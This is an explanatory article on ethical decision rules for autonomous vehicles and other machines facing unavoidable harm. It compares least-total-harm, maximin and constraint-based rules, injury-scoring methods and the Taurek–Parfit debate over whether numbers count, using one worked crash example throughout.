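# Ethical decision rules for autonomous systems choosing among known outcomes

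## What it means to choose among known outcomes

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, delivery drone or care-home robot, that acts without a person approving each step. Sometimes every action open to such a system will hurt somebody. An ethical decision rule determines which action the system should take, given the available actions and what each would do to the people involved. Predicting those effects is a separate task. Philosophers and engineers have proposed many such rules, mostly for cars, and the rules prescribe different actions even when everyone agrees on the facts of the crash.

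Take as a running example a car with two passengers that is going too fast to stop in time. If it brakes in its lane ("brake"), it hits two pedestrians. If it steers to one side ("cyclist"), it hits a cyclist. If it steers to the other ("barrier"), it runs into a barrier and hurts its own passengers. Nobody is at fault. On a scale from 0 (unharmed) to 100 (dead), the harms are these:

| Option | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Cyclist | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 |
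|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Barrier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

An *option* is an action the system can take at the moment of choice. An *outcome* is everything morally relevant that follows if the system takes an option, including who suffers harm and how. Each row of the table is a *harm profile*, a list of the harms each affected person suffers under one option. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, calls this layout a person-consequence table and recommends it when the difficulty lies in how costs and benefits are distributed among people.

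An outcome includes more than its harm profile. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) also includes the kind of action, such as whether the car killed a pedestrian or merely allowed the pedestrian to die. On this view, two options could have identical harm profiles but different outcomes, because in one the car swerved at its victim and in the other the victim was already in front of it. The table above omits this difference. Bradley's test allows a table to omit a feature only if the choice is not sensitive to it, and under some moral rules the choice is plainly sensitive to the kind of action.

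### Certainty, risk and uncertainty

The usual textbook division of decision problems follows Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). A decision maker chooses under *certainty* if each action always leads to one specific outcome. Under *risk*, an action may lead to any of several outcomes, and the decision maker knows the probability of each. Under *uncertainty*, an action may also lead to any of several outcomes, but their probabilities are unknown or not even meaningful.

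The running example is a choice under certainty. If one of the pedestrians might jump clear, and the car had a probability for that, the same crash would be a choice under risk. If no sensible probability were available, it would be a choice under uncertainty. Certainty is the limiting case of risk in which every probability is 0 or 1. Authors define these terms differently. Bradley, for example, uses "uncertainty" to include cases where the decision maker can still judge how probable things are, and reserves "ignorance" for cases where she knows nothing about the probabilities.

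The best-known choices under certainty are trolley cases. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway trolley who can stay on the track and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. Keeling gives four conditions for the self-driving version:

1. The car must choose one of two actions.
2. It knows what the consequences of each action will be.
3. Each action distributes benefits and burdens over at least two affected parties.
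4. No action satisfies the interests of all of these parties.

The running example has three options where Keeling has two, but the other conditions don't depend on the number of options, and the example meets them all. The outcome of each option is known, and every option hurts some of the five people and spares others. A trolley case, then, is a choice under certainty in which every option harms someone and the interests of those affected conflict.

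No real car has knowledge this complete, which is a common objection to trolley cases. The idealisation is still useful because it removes every disagreement about facts, so any disagreement that remains must be about morality.

Most of the literature is about cars, but other autonomous systems face the same kind of choice. A drone that loses power over a crowded park must choose where to come down. A care robot that finds two residents on the floor can help only one of them first. A program that allocates donor organs gives a liver to one patient and leaves another waiting, and the harm is in going without. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 machines with some ethical theory built in, lists caring for the elderly and counselling suicidal people among the tasks that machines would have to perform morally. It adds that it is far from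 clear what standard to use to check whether a machine has done so.

### Why prediction does not settle the choice

Bradley advises a decision maker choosing under certainty to pick the option she considers best. This advice is sound, but it does not help someone who does not yet know which option is best. In the running example, a perfect crash simulator could predict every injury, with harms of 90 for the cyclist and 70 for each of two passengers. It could not settle whether one harm of 90 is worse than two harms of 70, because that is not a question of prediction.

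*Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (Lin, 2016) argues that any decision to strike one object instead of another requires relative weights for the two. Science and engineering cannot discover those weights, so people have to set them and ideally agree on them.

It might seem that the problem belongs only to artificial cases, and that a car reasoning with probabilities could escape it. Keeling shows why it could not. The standard rule for choices under risk is to maximise expected utility, which for an action *a* is

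EU(*a*) = Σ cr(ωᵢ) · u(xᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is one way the world might be, cr(ωᵢ) is the car's degree of belief that the world is that way, xᵢ is the outcome of *a* in that world, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of that outcome. Under certainty, one degree of belief is 1 and the others are 0, so the sum equals the value of a single outcome. Under risk, the sum covers several outcomes, but somebody still has to decide whether u should depend on harm alone or also on fairness, responsibility, or the difference between killing and letting die. Keeling concludes that there is no point in talking about expected utility before settling what utility is, and trolley cases are a means of settling it.

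Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, doubts that traffic law could supply the ranking, and borrows an example from Lin. A tree branch blocks the lane and nothing is coming the other way. A reasonable driver would cross the double yellow line, but a car that only obeys the law would wait until someone clears the branch. Lawmakers could write an exception for branches, but they would then need computer-readable definitions of words like "obstruction" and "safe", and another exception for the next case. Since traffic law handles even this simple case poorly, it is unlikely to contain a ready answer for the cyclist.

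### Why the designer has to decide beforehand

Human drivers face such moments too, but society does not expect them to have worked out an ethical theory beforehand. Lin observes that a driver who is startled by a small animal, swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family is unlikely to be prosecuted for that alone, because a split-second reaction involves no forethought, malice or negligence. A programmer writes the car's response a year or more before the crash, with time to think, so the same swerve would be a decision rather than a reflex. In a 2015 interview on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Lin called this "pre-scripting the accident".

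Handing control back to a person at the last moment does not avoid this, because the crash would be over before the person could respond. Lin cites simulator experiments in which drivers who had been reading or napping needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the situation, while a typical accident allows one or two seconds for a reaction. According to Goodall, a passenger car travelling at 100 km/h needs only about three seconds to stop.

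Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, note that some ethical standards may take too long to compute in a safety-critical situation, so designers need faster approximations. They expect that designing simplified rules for a self-driving car's critical situations will require both ethicists and computer scientists.

If a manufacturer chooses not to write such a rule, its emergency code still determines what the car hits, and so ranks pedestrians against cyclists without the manufacturer intending it. In the running example, a car programmed to "brake hard and stay in lane" hits the pedestrians every time. A car programmed to protect its occupants avoids the barrier. Lin points out that such a car would collide with the lightest object available, which here is probably the cyclist.

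Lin gives a more disturbing example, in which a self-driving car waits at an intersection while children cross in front of it. The car detects that a pickup truck is about to hit it from behind. Following a seemingly harmless instruction to avoid a crash when it safely can, it turns right, out of the way. Its passenger avoids whiplash, but the truck continues through the gap and kills some of the children. No one programmed the car to sacrifice them; the programmer had not considered who else could be harmed when it moved.

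An autonomous system also cannot avoid the choice by doing nothing. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes an exercise in which an empty driverless car, waiting at a red light, computes that a human-driven car crossing on green is about to hit a pedestrian. The driverless car can move forward and block the other car, or stay where it is. If it has no instructions for this case, it will stay, and the pedestrian will be hit, just as if the designer had deliberately chosen that outcome. Tolmeijer and colleagues make the general point that a decision not to act has its own moral dimension.

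The same holds in ordinary driving. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes how a motion planner generates many possible paths, scores each one, and follows the path with the best score. The score usually combines progress towards the destination, safety and comfort. Such a planner distributes risk among road users whether or not its designers meant it to. If the scoring formula has no term for the risk to cyclists, the designers have in effect given that risk a weight of zero. For this reason, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats following distance, emergency braking and the way a car passes cyclists as moral choices, and ranks them as more serious than the occasional dilemma. These choices may well account for most of the harm, but that is no reason to leave the dilemma unanswered.

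A harder problem is that many cars learn to drive from data, so there may be no line of code that could contain a moral rule. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) replies that whatever values would rightly guide direct programming should, as far as possible, guide the design of these systems too. Keeling gives a more exact reply by separating a decision procedure, a method for deliberating, from a criterion of rightness, which explains why an action is right or wrong. A moral rule can be a criterion of rightness without being a decision procedure. For example, engineers can use the least-total-harm rule to judge what a trained car did in a thousand simulated crashes, even if the car never calculates total harm.

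### Where the rules part

Three families of moral rule dominate the discussion of crashes. *Consequentialist* rules rank options by how good or bad their results are overall, so that a large enough saving for some people can outweigh a harm to another. In the simplest version, the *least-total-harm rule*, the system adds up the harms over all persons and takes the option with the smallest sum. *Deontological* rules hold actions to duties and prohibitions, and an action that breaches one is wrong even if it would bring about the better result. Their typical form is the *constraint*, a prohibition that removes an option whatever good it would do. *Contractualist* rules ask whether each affected person, taken singly, could accept the option, so that small complaints from many people do not add up to one large complaint. One rule in this spirit is *maximin*: take the option whose worst-off person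 is least badly off. (Tolmeijer and colleagues also discuss virtue ethics, which looks to the character of the agent, but builders of ethical machines have seldom used it.)

Each family has able defenders and awkward cases. Applied to the running example, they come out as follows:

| Option | Total harm | Harm to the worst-off person | Turns harm onto someone not already in its path? |
|---|---|---|---|
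| Brake | 160 | 80 | No |
| Cyclist | 90 | 90 | Yes |
| Barrier | 140 | 70 | Yes |

Under the least-total-harm rule, the car chooses "cyclist", because its total harm of 90 is lower than 140 for "barrier" and 160 for "brake". Under maximin, it chooses "barrier", because the worst-off person suffers 70, compared with 80 or 90 in the other options. A ban on redirecting harm onto people not already in its path rules out "cyclist". It also rules out "barrier", because the passengers would be unharmed if the car stayed in its lane. The car must then choose "brake", even though it has the largest total harm.

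The results depend partly on the scores. If the cyclist's injury scored 60 instead of 90, maximin would favour "cyclist", as the least-total-harm rule does. The ban would still allow only "brake", whatever the scores, as long as the people in the car's path stayed the same.

This kind of disagreement also appears in the 200 crash scenarios that Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote for *The Ethical Decision Head*. In each scenario, braking cannot prevent a collision, and the car can hold its course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers labelled each scenario twice, once with the action that minimises pedestrian casualties and once with the action that fits a "Kantian" duty to stay on course. The Kantian label is always "maintain course", but the casualty label is "maintain course" in only 60 scenarios, so the two rules conflict in the other 140. Because the scenarios are invented,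 this share doesn't show how often the rules would conflict on a real road.

The optional penalty for the Kantian rule in their code applies only to a swerve that hits a pedestrian. It would not apply to a swerve into a barrier, even though their own labels call for staying on course. Their casualty term counts pedestrians but not passengers, so in the running example it would rank "barrier" above "brake" however badly the passengers were hurt. The least-total-harm rule also counts the passengers' injuries, which brings the total for "barrier" to 140.

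## Scoring the harm in each outcome

The running example gave the harm scores. In practice, a designer has to assign them before any rule can compare the options, which means deciding what counts as harm and how much each party's harm counts. Two cars that follow the same rule in the same crash can act differently because their designers scored the injuries differently.

### Deaths or graded injuries

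The simplest score is the number of deaths. It needs little data and avoids arguments about how many broken legs are as bad as a death. But it gives the same score to a crash that paralyses five people and a crash that bruises them. Nobody dies in the running example, so counting only deaths would give all three of the car's options the same score.

Engineers usually score harm by grading injuries. The standard medical tool is the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which rates each injury from 0 to 6. Researchers write "MAIS3+" for a person whose worst injury rates 3 ("serious") or higher. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) lists the speeds at which the risk of such injuries becomes significant, usually defined as a 10% chance. For people in a car, the threshold is a sudden change in speed of 28 km/h in a frontal crash, but only 20 km/h when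 another vehicle strikes the driver's side. For a pedestrian it is about 25 km/h, though that figure uses a slightly different injury measure.

The motion planner of Geisslinger and colleagues uses the probability of a MAIS3+ injury as its harm score, from 0 to 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here Δv is the person's change in speed during the crash, and c_area depends on the point of impact. The researchers fitted the constants to US crash records, separately for vehicle occupants and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately do not judge whether death is worse than a lifelong injury, so a crash certain to break someone's thigh scores 1, the same as a crash certain to kill them.

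*EPSM* (2025), a metric for how safely a car perceives its surroundings, scores a collision from 0.8 to 1 if death is at least as likely as not, from 0.2 to 0.8 if a serious (MAIS3+) injury is, and at most 0.2 if only a milder injury is. Crash data can supply the probabilities, but starting the range for death at 0.8 was a human choice. A single formula may also fit some parts of the severity scale better than others. In the crash model from *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), for instance, knowing whether a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was involved helped mainly to separate minor injury from no injury.

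Any cut-off on such a scale can decide the result. Suppose the car counts only people with life-threatening injuries, and that a score of 85 or more qualifies. The table shows this count beside some alternatives:

| What the car minimises | Brake | Cyclist | Barrier | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all harm | 160 | 90 | 140 | Cyclist |
| People harmed at 65 or more | 2 | 1 | 2 | Cyclist |
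| People harmed at 75 or more | 2 | 1 | 0 | Barrier |
| People harmed at 85 or more | 0 | 1 | 0 | Brake or barrier |
| Deaths | 0 | 0 | 0 | No difference |

The choice of outcome can depend on whether the system minimises total harm or the greatest harm to any one person. For example, one outcome might injure a cyclist, with a harm score of 85, and another might injure two pedestrians, with a score of 80 each. Injuring the cyclist is the better outcome by total harm, because 85 is less than 160. It becomes the worse one when only the greatest individual harm is counted, because 85 is more than 80 and the number of pedestrians no longer matters.

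### From crash data to a choice

*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) covers the whole calculation, from a car's speed to its decision. In the simulations, a car brakes ten metres from a rigid barrier. It can stay on course and hit the barrier, which hurts only its occupants, or steer into a group of up to four pedestrians.

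They estimate a pedestrian's injuries from the impact speed, using records of real crashes. In one British sample of 108 crashes, a third of the pedestrians hit at 20–30 km/h had severe injuries and none died, while half of those hit above 60 km/h died. For the occupants, they estimate how far the front of the car crumples, using a simple spring model fitted to a detailed computer simulation of a 2010 Toyota Yaris. The Yaris can crumple by 59 cm before the damage reaches the cabin.

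Pickering and Burnham then put both measures on one five-level scale. The middle level corresponds to a crumple of about 58 cm for occupants and an impact at about 56 km/h for pedestrians. Treating these as equal favours the occupants, because a 58 cm crumple leaves the cabin intact, while every pedestrian in the British sample hit at 50–60 km/h was severely injured or killed.

The five levels cost 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400 points per person, with values in between for crashes that fall between two levels. The steep rise is meant to keep the car away from the worst crashes. One algorithm, which the researchers call deontological, always stays on course and hits the barrier. The other takes the path with the lower cost. According to their cost figures, this is the largest group of pedestrians that the least-cost car would hit to avoid the barrier:

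| Speed before braking | No occupants | One occupant | Two occupants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s (43 km/h) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 m/s (58 km/h) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(Their commentary has the car choosing the barrier in two of the 16 m/s cases, but the costs point to the pedestrians.)

The last entry in the table is wrong because the researchers swapped two percentages. With two occupants at 20 m/s, the car crumples by 69 cm, which they place 29% in level three and 71% in level four. Their formula then gives 0.29 × 36 + 0.71 × 576, or about 417 points per occupant and 834 for both, but the published score is 390. Hitting three pedestrians scores 715, so with the correct figure the car would steer into them to spare the two occupants.

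Pickering and Burnham add up the costs over all their cases and find a lower total for the least-cost algorithm. This result was almost inevitable, since in every case that algorithm picks the lower of the same two costs.

Steep weights would also change the result in the running example. If the five levels were 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on the example's harm scale, "barrier" would score 612 points, "brake" 1,152 and "cyclist" 7,488. The car would choose "barrier", as it does under maximin, because one very bad injury would count for more than two fairly bad ones.

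### Life-years, property and animals

A graded score still treats a death at 20 and a death at 90 alike. An alternative is to count the years of life lost under each option. Health economists often adjust each year for its quality as well. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, suggests that a crash metric could start from the value-of-life estimates used in medicine and in choosing organ recipients.

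The argument for counting life-years is that death is bad largely because it takes away a person's future, and a 20-year-old usually has more of it to lose. The argument against is that an old person who dies loses all the life they have left, and has as strong a claim to keep it as anyone. Adjusting life-years for quality raises a further objection, because it gives less weight to a year of a disabled person's life. Life-years are also harder to estimate for a car, which has only a camera image and perhaps one second to decide, than for a program that allocates livers using medical records.

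Suppose the cyclist is 20 and expects to live 60 more years, the passengers are in their seventies and expect 15 more each, and the pedestrians expect 40 more each. If a harm of 90 takes away 90% of someone's remaining years (a crude assumption), the total loss is 54 life-years for "cyclist", 21 for "barrier" and 64 for "brake", so the car would choose "barrier".

Property damage is easier to score. Goodall ranks death as worse than injury and injury as worse than property damage, while Geisslinger and colleagues leave property out. Converting every harm into money causes problems, because the car would then hit the cheaper of two vehicles, and enough property damage could outweigh a broken leg. Leaving property out is also odd, since a falling drone would then score landing on a parked car the same as landing on an empty patch of grass. The obvious compromise is to count property only when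 the harm to people is equal.

Animals can suffer, which is a reason to rank them above objects. *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios* (Millan Blanquel, 2021) ranks people first, then animals, then objects under all five of the thesis's ethical settings. The scoring is less convincing. An option gets 0.4 if the car cannot avoid pedestrians, 0.3 for vehicles, 0.2 for animals and 0.1 for objects, plus a severity value from US fatality statistics. The severity values reflect the total deaths from each type of crash rather than the danger of a single crash, so a rear-end collision scores 0.072 and a head-on collision only 0.010. Multiplying the two numbers instead of adding them led to the same choices, but only in a handful of scenarios with three possible manoeuvres.

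### Age, sex and fault

A designer could use a person's age to predict an injury, or to decide how much that injury matters. Evans and colleagues warn against confusing these uses, because they can favour opposite choices. Goodall cites an analysis of fatal US crashes in which a 70-year-old driver was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in the same collision, and a woman was 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age. Minimising expected deaths would therefore favour hitting the 20-year-old, while minimising lost life-years might well favour hitting the 70-year-old.

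Ignoring personal traits such as age and sex makes the predictions of harm less accurate, which could lead to more deaths over many crashes. Using them exposes some people to more danger because of traits they did not choose. Goodall expects that many people would find a car that scans faces for this purpose disturbing. Millan Blanquel also objects on privacy grounds, because the car might need other vehicles to transmit information about who is sitting in them. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejects distinctions by age or sex, whatever surveys find about public preferences.

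Fault is different because people have some control over it. Geisslinger and colleagues multiply the risk to a person by 1 − *r*, where *r* measures that person's responsibility for the danger. They set *r* partly by whether the person broke traffic rules, and keep it below 1 so that everyone's safety counts. They argue this is fair to careful road users. It may also deter pedestrians who would otherwise step in front of self-driving cars, knowing the cars will stop.

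Nobody is at fault in the running example. If the pedestrians had crossed against a red light and the car counted their harm at half weight, the total for "brake" would fall from 160 to 80, making "brake" the best option under the least-total-harm rule. Any discount above 44% would be enough. The effect is weaker in the actual planner, because other parts of its formula count everyone's risk in full. Goodall holds that a car should protect people at fault as well as its own occupants. Serious injury is a harsh penalty for jaywalking, and a car has very little time to tell a reckless adult from a child chasing a ball.

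### Passengers and outsiders

Evans and colleagues give the case for favouring passengers. A passenger may see the car as acting on her behalf, and expect it to protect her and her family as she would if she were driving. A car that ignored this expectation might also sell poorly. Evans and colleagues want loyalty to passengers to be one consideration among several, so that the car still takes everyone else's safety into account. The case against favouring passengers is that pedestrians get no benefit from the ride and never agreed to its risks, and passengers already have seat belts and a crumple zone.

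*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports 683 simulated traffic scenarios, run with a planner that minimised the risk to the car, the risk to everyone else, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's risk, minimising the average raised the car's risk by 7.5–8.7% and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4–22.3%. Minimising only the risk to everyone else gave the worst overall result. The other simulated road users did not react to the car, so the figures on a real road could differ.

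A planner can make this trade only if it scores the parties separately. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) does this by giving each possible collision one risk value for the car and another for the other road user. In the running example, giving passengers extra weight doesn't change the result of the least-total-harm rule, because the car already chooses "cyclist", which spares them. But if a passenger's injury counts for less than about 64% of an outsider's, the car chooses "barrier".

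### Ethical Valence Theory

Evans and colleagues combine several of these choices in a procedure they call Ethical Valence Theory. Every road user has a claim not to be harmed, which is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each also has a *valence*, which represents how strongly society wants that claim protected. A *moral profile* then determines how the car trades the claims against each other. The procedure has four steps:

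1. The car checks whether every available action would endanger its passengers, endanger others or break traffic law. If so, it stops its normal planning and treats the situation as a dilemma.
2. It estimates the harm to each party under each action, by multiplying the change in speed by a vulnerability factor. The factor is 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury.
3. It ranks the parties by valence. In the published illustration young pedestrians come first, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers.
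4. It applies the moral profile that its designers chose. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the party with the highest valence, unless that would put its own passengers at risk of severe injury. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers, unless that would put someone with a higher valence at risk of severe injury.

Evans and colleagues try this on a car that can hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall. At 27 km/h, the altruist car hits the wall and the egoist car hits the pedestrian, as their names suggest. At 54 km/h, every option carries a risk of severe injury, so the altruist car defaults to protecting its passengers and runs over the pedestrian, while the egoist car drives into the wall. The researchers concede that switching completely from one party to the other may seem extreme, and say that compromises are possible.

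When three parties are involved, the procedure can also ignore serious harm to one of them. Suppose that in the running example the pedestrians have the highest valence and severe injury starts at 75. An altruist car can protect the pedestrians equally well by choosing "cyclist" or "barrier". It breaks such ties in favour of its passengers, so it hits the cyclist without taking the cyclist's harm of 90 into account.

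A later version avoids this by turning valences into numerical weights. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, feed the weights into three decision rules:

- The utilitarian rule minimises Σ *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, where *h*ᵢ is the expected harm to person *i* and *w*ᵢ is that person's valence.
- The contractarian rule minimises the largest weighted harm, as long as the harm to everyone else stays below a danger threshold. It first removes actions that break traffic law or endanger uninvolved people, such as driving onto the pavement.
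- The egalitarian rule multiplies each weighted harm by a variance term, which is meant to penalise very unequal distributions.

The weights also apply in ordinary driving, where the car stays farther from people with stronger claims. Under the utilitarian rule, giving the cyclist a weight above about 1.56 and everyone else a weight of 1 would change the choice in the running example from "cyclist" to "barrier".

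Evans and colleagues say valences should reflect factors such as vulnerability, fairness or liability, and not a person's popularity. Including vulnerability is doubtful, because the harm score already accounts for it. The cyclist scores 90 partly because a bicycle has no bodywork, and a weight for vulnerability would count that twice. To set the weights, Evans and colleagues suggest choosing some standard cases, deciding what the car should do in each, and looking for weights that produce those answers. People then make the moral judgement when they choose the cases and answers.

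### The helmet problem

Goodall describes a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The helmeted rider would probably suffer less, so a car that minimises injury would hit that rider. For the same reason, it would hit the vehicle with the better safety rating, which makes people who paid for protection more likely to be hit.

Goodall objects that riders with helmets would be the ones hit every time. Evans and colleagues add that riders might stop wearing helmets, which would make the roads more dangerous. This effect is probably small, since a rider is much more likely to need a helmet in an ordinary crash than to meet a car choosing between two riders. The unfairness remains even if no one changes their behaviour. Aiming for the rider without a helmet would be no better, because it would cause a worse injury and the car would appear to punish people who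 ignore helmet laws.

Rules that don't add up harm can have this problem. In the running example, maximin also switches to "cyclist" once the cyclist's score falls to 60, so a helmet that lowered the score that far would make the car steer towards its wearer.

One repair is to ignore protective equipment and score the injury an average rider would suffer. Geisslinger and colleagues' formula already does this, since its inputs are mass, speed, angle and point of impact. The helmeted cyclist would again score 90 and maximin would choose "barrier", but two passengers would then each suffer an injury of 70 to spare the cyclist one that would really be 60.

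Another fix is to keep the accurate prediction but give the helmeted rider a higher valence to cancel the disadvantage. If the predicted harm is 60 for the helmeted rider and 90 for the other, weighting the helmeted rider's harm by 1.5 makes the scores equal. But a helmet helps more in some crashes than in others, so no single weight would suit them all. A designer could also judge the scoring policy by its effects on all crashes, including any change in how many riders wear helmets. That would require evidence about how riders respond, and if they didn't respond, the complaint about fairness would remain unanswered.

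Leaving safety equipment out of the harm score is the simplest of these repairs, but it is hard to decide which other kinds of protection to leave out. Geisslinger and colleagues' formula still distinguishes people in vehicles from people on foot or on bicycles, so a car using it to minimise harm would usually hit another car rather than a cyclist. Few people would object to that, although the other driver also paid for protection, just as someone who buys safety equipment does.

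## Choosing the least total harm

Once a designer has scored the harms, the least-total-harm rule needs only addition. If hᵢ(*a*) is the harm that person *i* suffers under option *a*, the total harm of that option is

T(*a*) = Σ hᵢ(*a*)

where the sum covers everyone. In the running example "cyclist" has the smallest total (90, against 140 for "barrier" and 160 for "brake"), so the car steers into the cyclist. It would do so even if the cyclist were certain to die, because a death scores 100 and the next-best option scores 140. With one passenger on board instead of two, "barrier" would score only 70 and the car would hit the barrier. Picking up a second passenger is enough to shift the harm from the people in the car to the cyclist.

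The rule descends from classical utilitarianism. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) summarises utilitarianism as the principle that an ethical action must maximise total net expected utility. Utility here means something valuable in itself, such as happiness, rather than whatever people prefer. The least-total-harm rule is narrower because it counts injuries but not benefits such as arriving on time.

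### The case for adding

The rule is attractive partly because it gives everyone equal weight. Ten points of harm add ten to the total whether they fall on the car's owner or on a stranger. A designer can still weight some people's harms differently, but then has to justify doing so.

The rule of least total harm nearly always identifies one option, because each option's harm scores can be added up. It fails only when two options tie for the lowest total. Prohibitions are less dependable, because two of them can together rule out every option. Each total depends on only one option, so a motion planner can score thousands of paths separately, and dropping a bad path never changes the order of the others.

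Another argument for the rule appeals to self-interest. Imagine someone who knows that the crash in the running example will happen, but not which of the five people she will be. If each role is equally likely, her expected harm is 160/5 = 32 under "brake", 90/5 = 18 under "cyclist" and 140/5 = 28 under "barrier". The option with the lowest total always has the lowest average too, so she would want the car to hit the cyclist, even if she cared about nobody but herself. (The economist John Harsanyi developed this reasoning formally.)

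This argument assumes that everyone has an equal chance of each role, but someone who cycles everywhere and owns no car is much more likely to be the cyclist. A person who especially dreads the worst injuries might also accept two chances in five of an injury rated 70 to avoid one chance in five of one rated 90. How the harm comes about may also matter, because the same odds would seem to favour letting surgeons kill one healthy person to supply organs for five others.

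### Whether harms to different people add up

People often accept a small harm now to avoid a larger one later, as when they go to the dentist. This makes sense because the same person suffers the harm and gets the benefit. When a car hits a cyclist to spare two passengers, the cyclist suffers all the harm and gets no benefit. The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a group as if it were one person, and so ignores the separateness of persons. In the running example, neither passenger would suffer the total harm of 140. Each would suffer at most 70, and the cyclist suffers 90 to prevent it.

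Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, goes further and denies that numbers matter even when the harms are equal. Six people will die without a certain drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. (A program that allocates organs could face a similar choice, since surgeons can sometimes split a donor liver between two patients.) Most people think that, other things being equal, the owner of the drug ought to save the five. Taurek's argument against this goes roughly as follows:

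1. Suppose the drug belongs to David. He may use it to save himself, and he wrongs nobody by doing so. If someone tells him that five deaths are worse than one, he can reply, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him.
2. If David may put his own life first, then another owner of the drug who cares about David may do the same for him.
3. So the owner has no duty to save the five simply because there are more of them. A real duty to save five lives would not disappear just because the owner happened to like David.
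4. An owner who has no favourite has no reason to prefer either side. The way to show equal concern is to toss a coin, which gives all six people the same chance.

Taurek would toss a coin even to decide between saving fifty people and saving one. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save five rather than one, because five are worth more to him. But he cares about a person's death because of what that person loses, and none of the fifty would lose more because the other forty-nine died too.

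Suppose all five people in the running example would suffer the same injury if hit. Taurek's reasoning suggests that the car should draw lots among its three options, which would give each person two chances in three of escaping unhurt. Under the least-total-harm rule, the car would hit the cyclist every time. Over 300 such crashes, drawing lots would injure about 500 people, compared with 300 if the car always hit the cyclist.

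Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David's permission covers only saving *his own* life, so a bystander who has nothing to lose does not share it. Even if a man may keep his arm rather than save a stranger's life, it does not follow that a third person, who could save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm without losing anything herself, may choose the arm. Taurek accepts that she may, a conclusion his second step commits him to. A car has no life or limbs of its own to protect, so its designers could appeal to David's permission only by arguing that the car acts on behalf of its passengers.

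Parfit also defends adding up suffering. Taurek finds a group's total pain a confused idea because nobody feels it. Anyone can understand that fifty headaches would involve more suffering than one if the same person had them all, and Parfit thinks "more suffering" means the same thing when fifty people have one headache each. Taurek could grant this and insist that the larger sum doesn't matter morally, but he would then have to accept that a million people in pain is no worse than one.

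Parfit thinks equal concern supports saving the larger group: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He grants that a coin toss has some value because it gives David a chance, but thinks saving five lives outweighs this. The toss also would not remove the unfairness of David's position, and would only make more depend on luck.

The slogan is not a proof, since a coin toss also counts each person once. Still, Parfit's position is the better one for writing rules, because a manufacturer would find it very hard to defend 200 extra injuries by saying that each victim had a fair chance of escape. But this settles only the case of equal harms. In the running example, the cyclist's injury would be worse than anyone else's, and people who think numbers count can still doubt whether two harms of 70 should outweigh one of 90.

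### Many bruises against one death

The doubt grows as the harms become more unequal. Suppose a car can either hit a motorcyclist, who will die, or swerve in front of a bus, whose driver will brake hard and leave 60 passengers with bruises that score 2 each. The bruises total 120, which is more than the 100 for the death, so the least-total-harm rule has the car kill the motorcyclist. With 49 passengers, the bruises would total 98 and the rule would have the car swerve.

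Changing the scores only changes how many minor harms it takes to outweigh a severe one. If a bruise scored 0.1, it would take 1,001 bruises to outweigh the death. Pickering and Burnham's steep scale scores the worst level 14,400 times as high as the lightest, so 14,401 of the lightest injuries would still outweigh one of the worst. Scoring bruises at zero would solve the problem, but the rule would then give the car no reason to avoid bruising 60 people, even when it easily could.

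Some people respond that a death is infinitely worse than a bruise, so no number of bruises could equal it. Parfit examines the same claim about agony and minor pain, and points out that a person might well choose one day of agony over a thousand days of minor pain. If so, the agony cannot be infinitely worse. He suggests that one great harm may still come first because the person facing it may have the more urgent claim to help, even if the many small harms are the worse outcome overall. Accepting this means giving up the idea that the right option is always the one with the best outcome.

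Defenders of adding up harms can reply that society already trades lives for small conveniences. A lower speed limit on motorways would prevent some deaths and delay millions of drivers by only a few minutes each, yet few people demand one. The comparison isn't exact, because a speed limit exposes everyone to a small risk, while the car's choice would certainly kill one particular motorcyclist. But it does show that never weighing lives against minor losses would change much more than crash algorithms.

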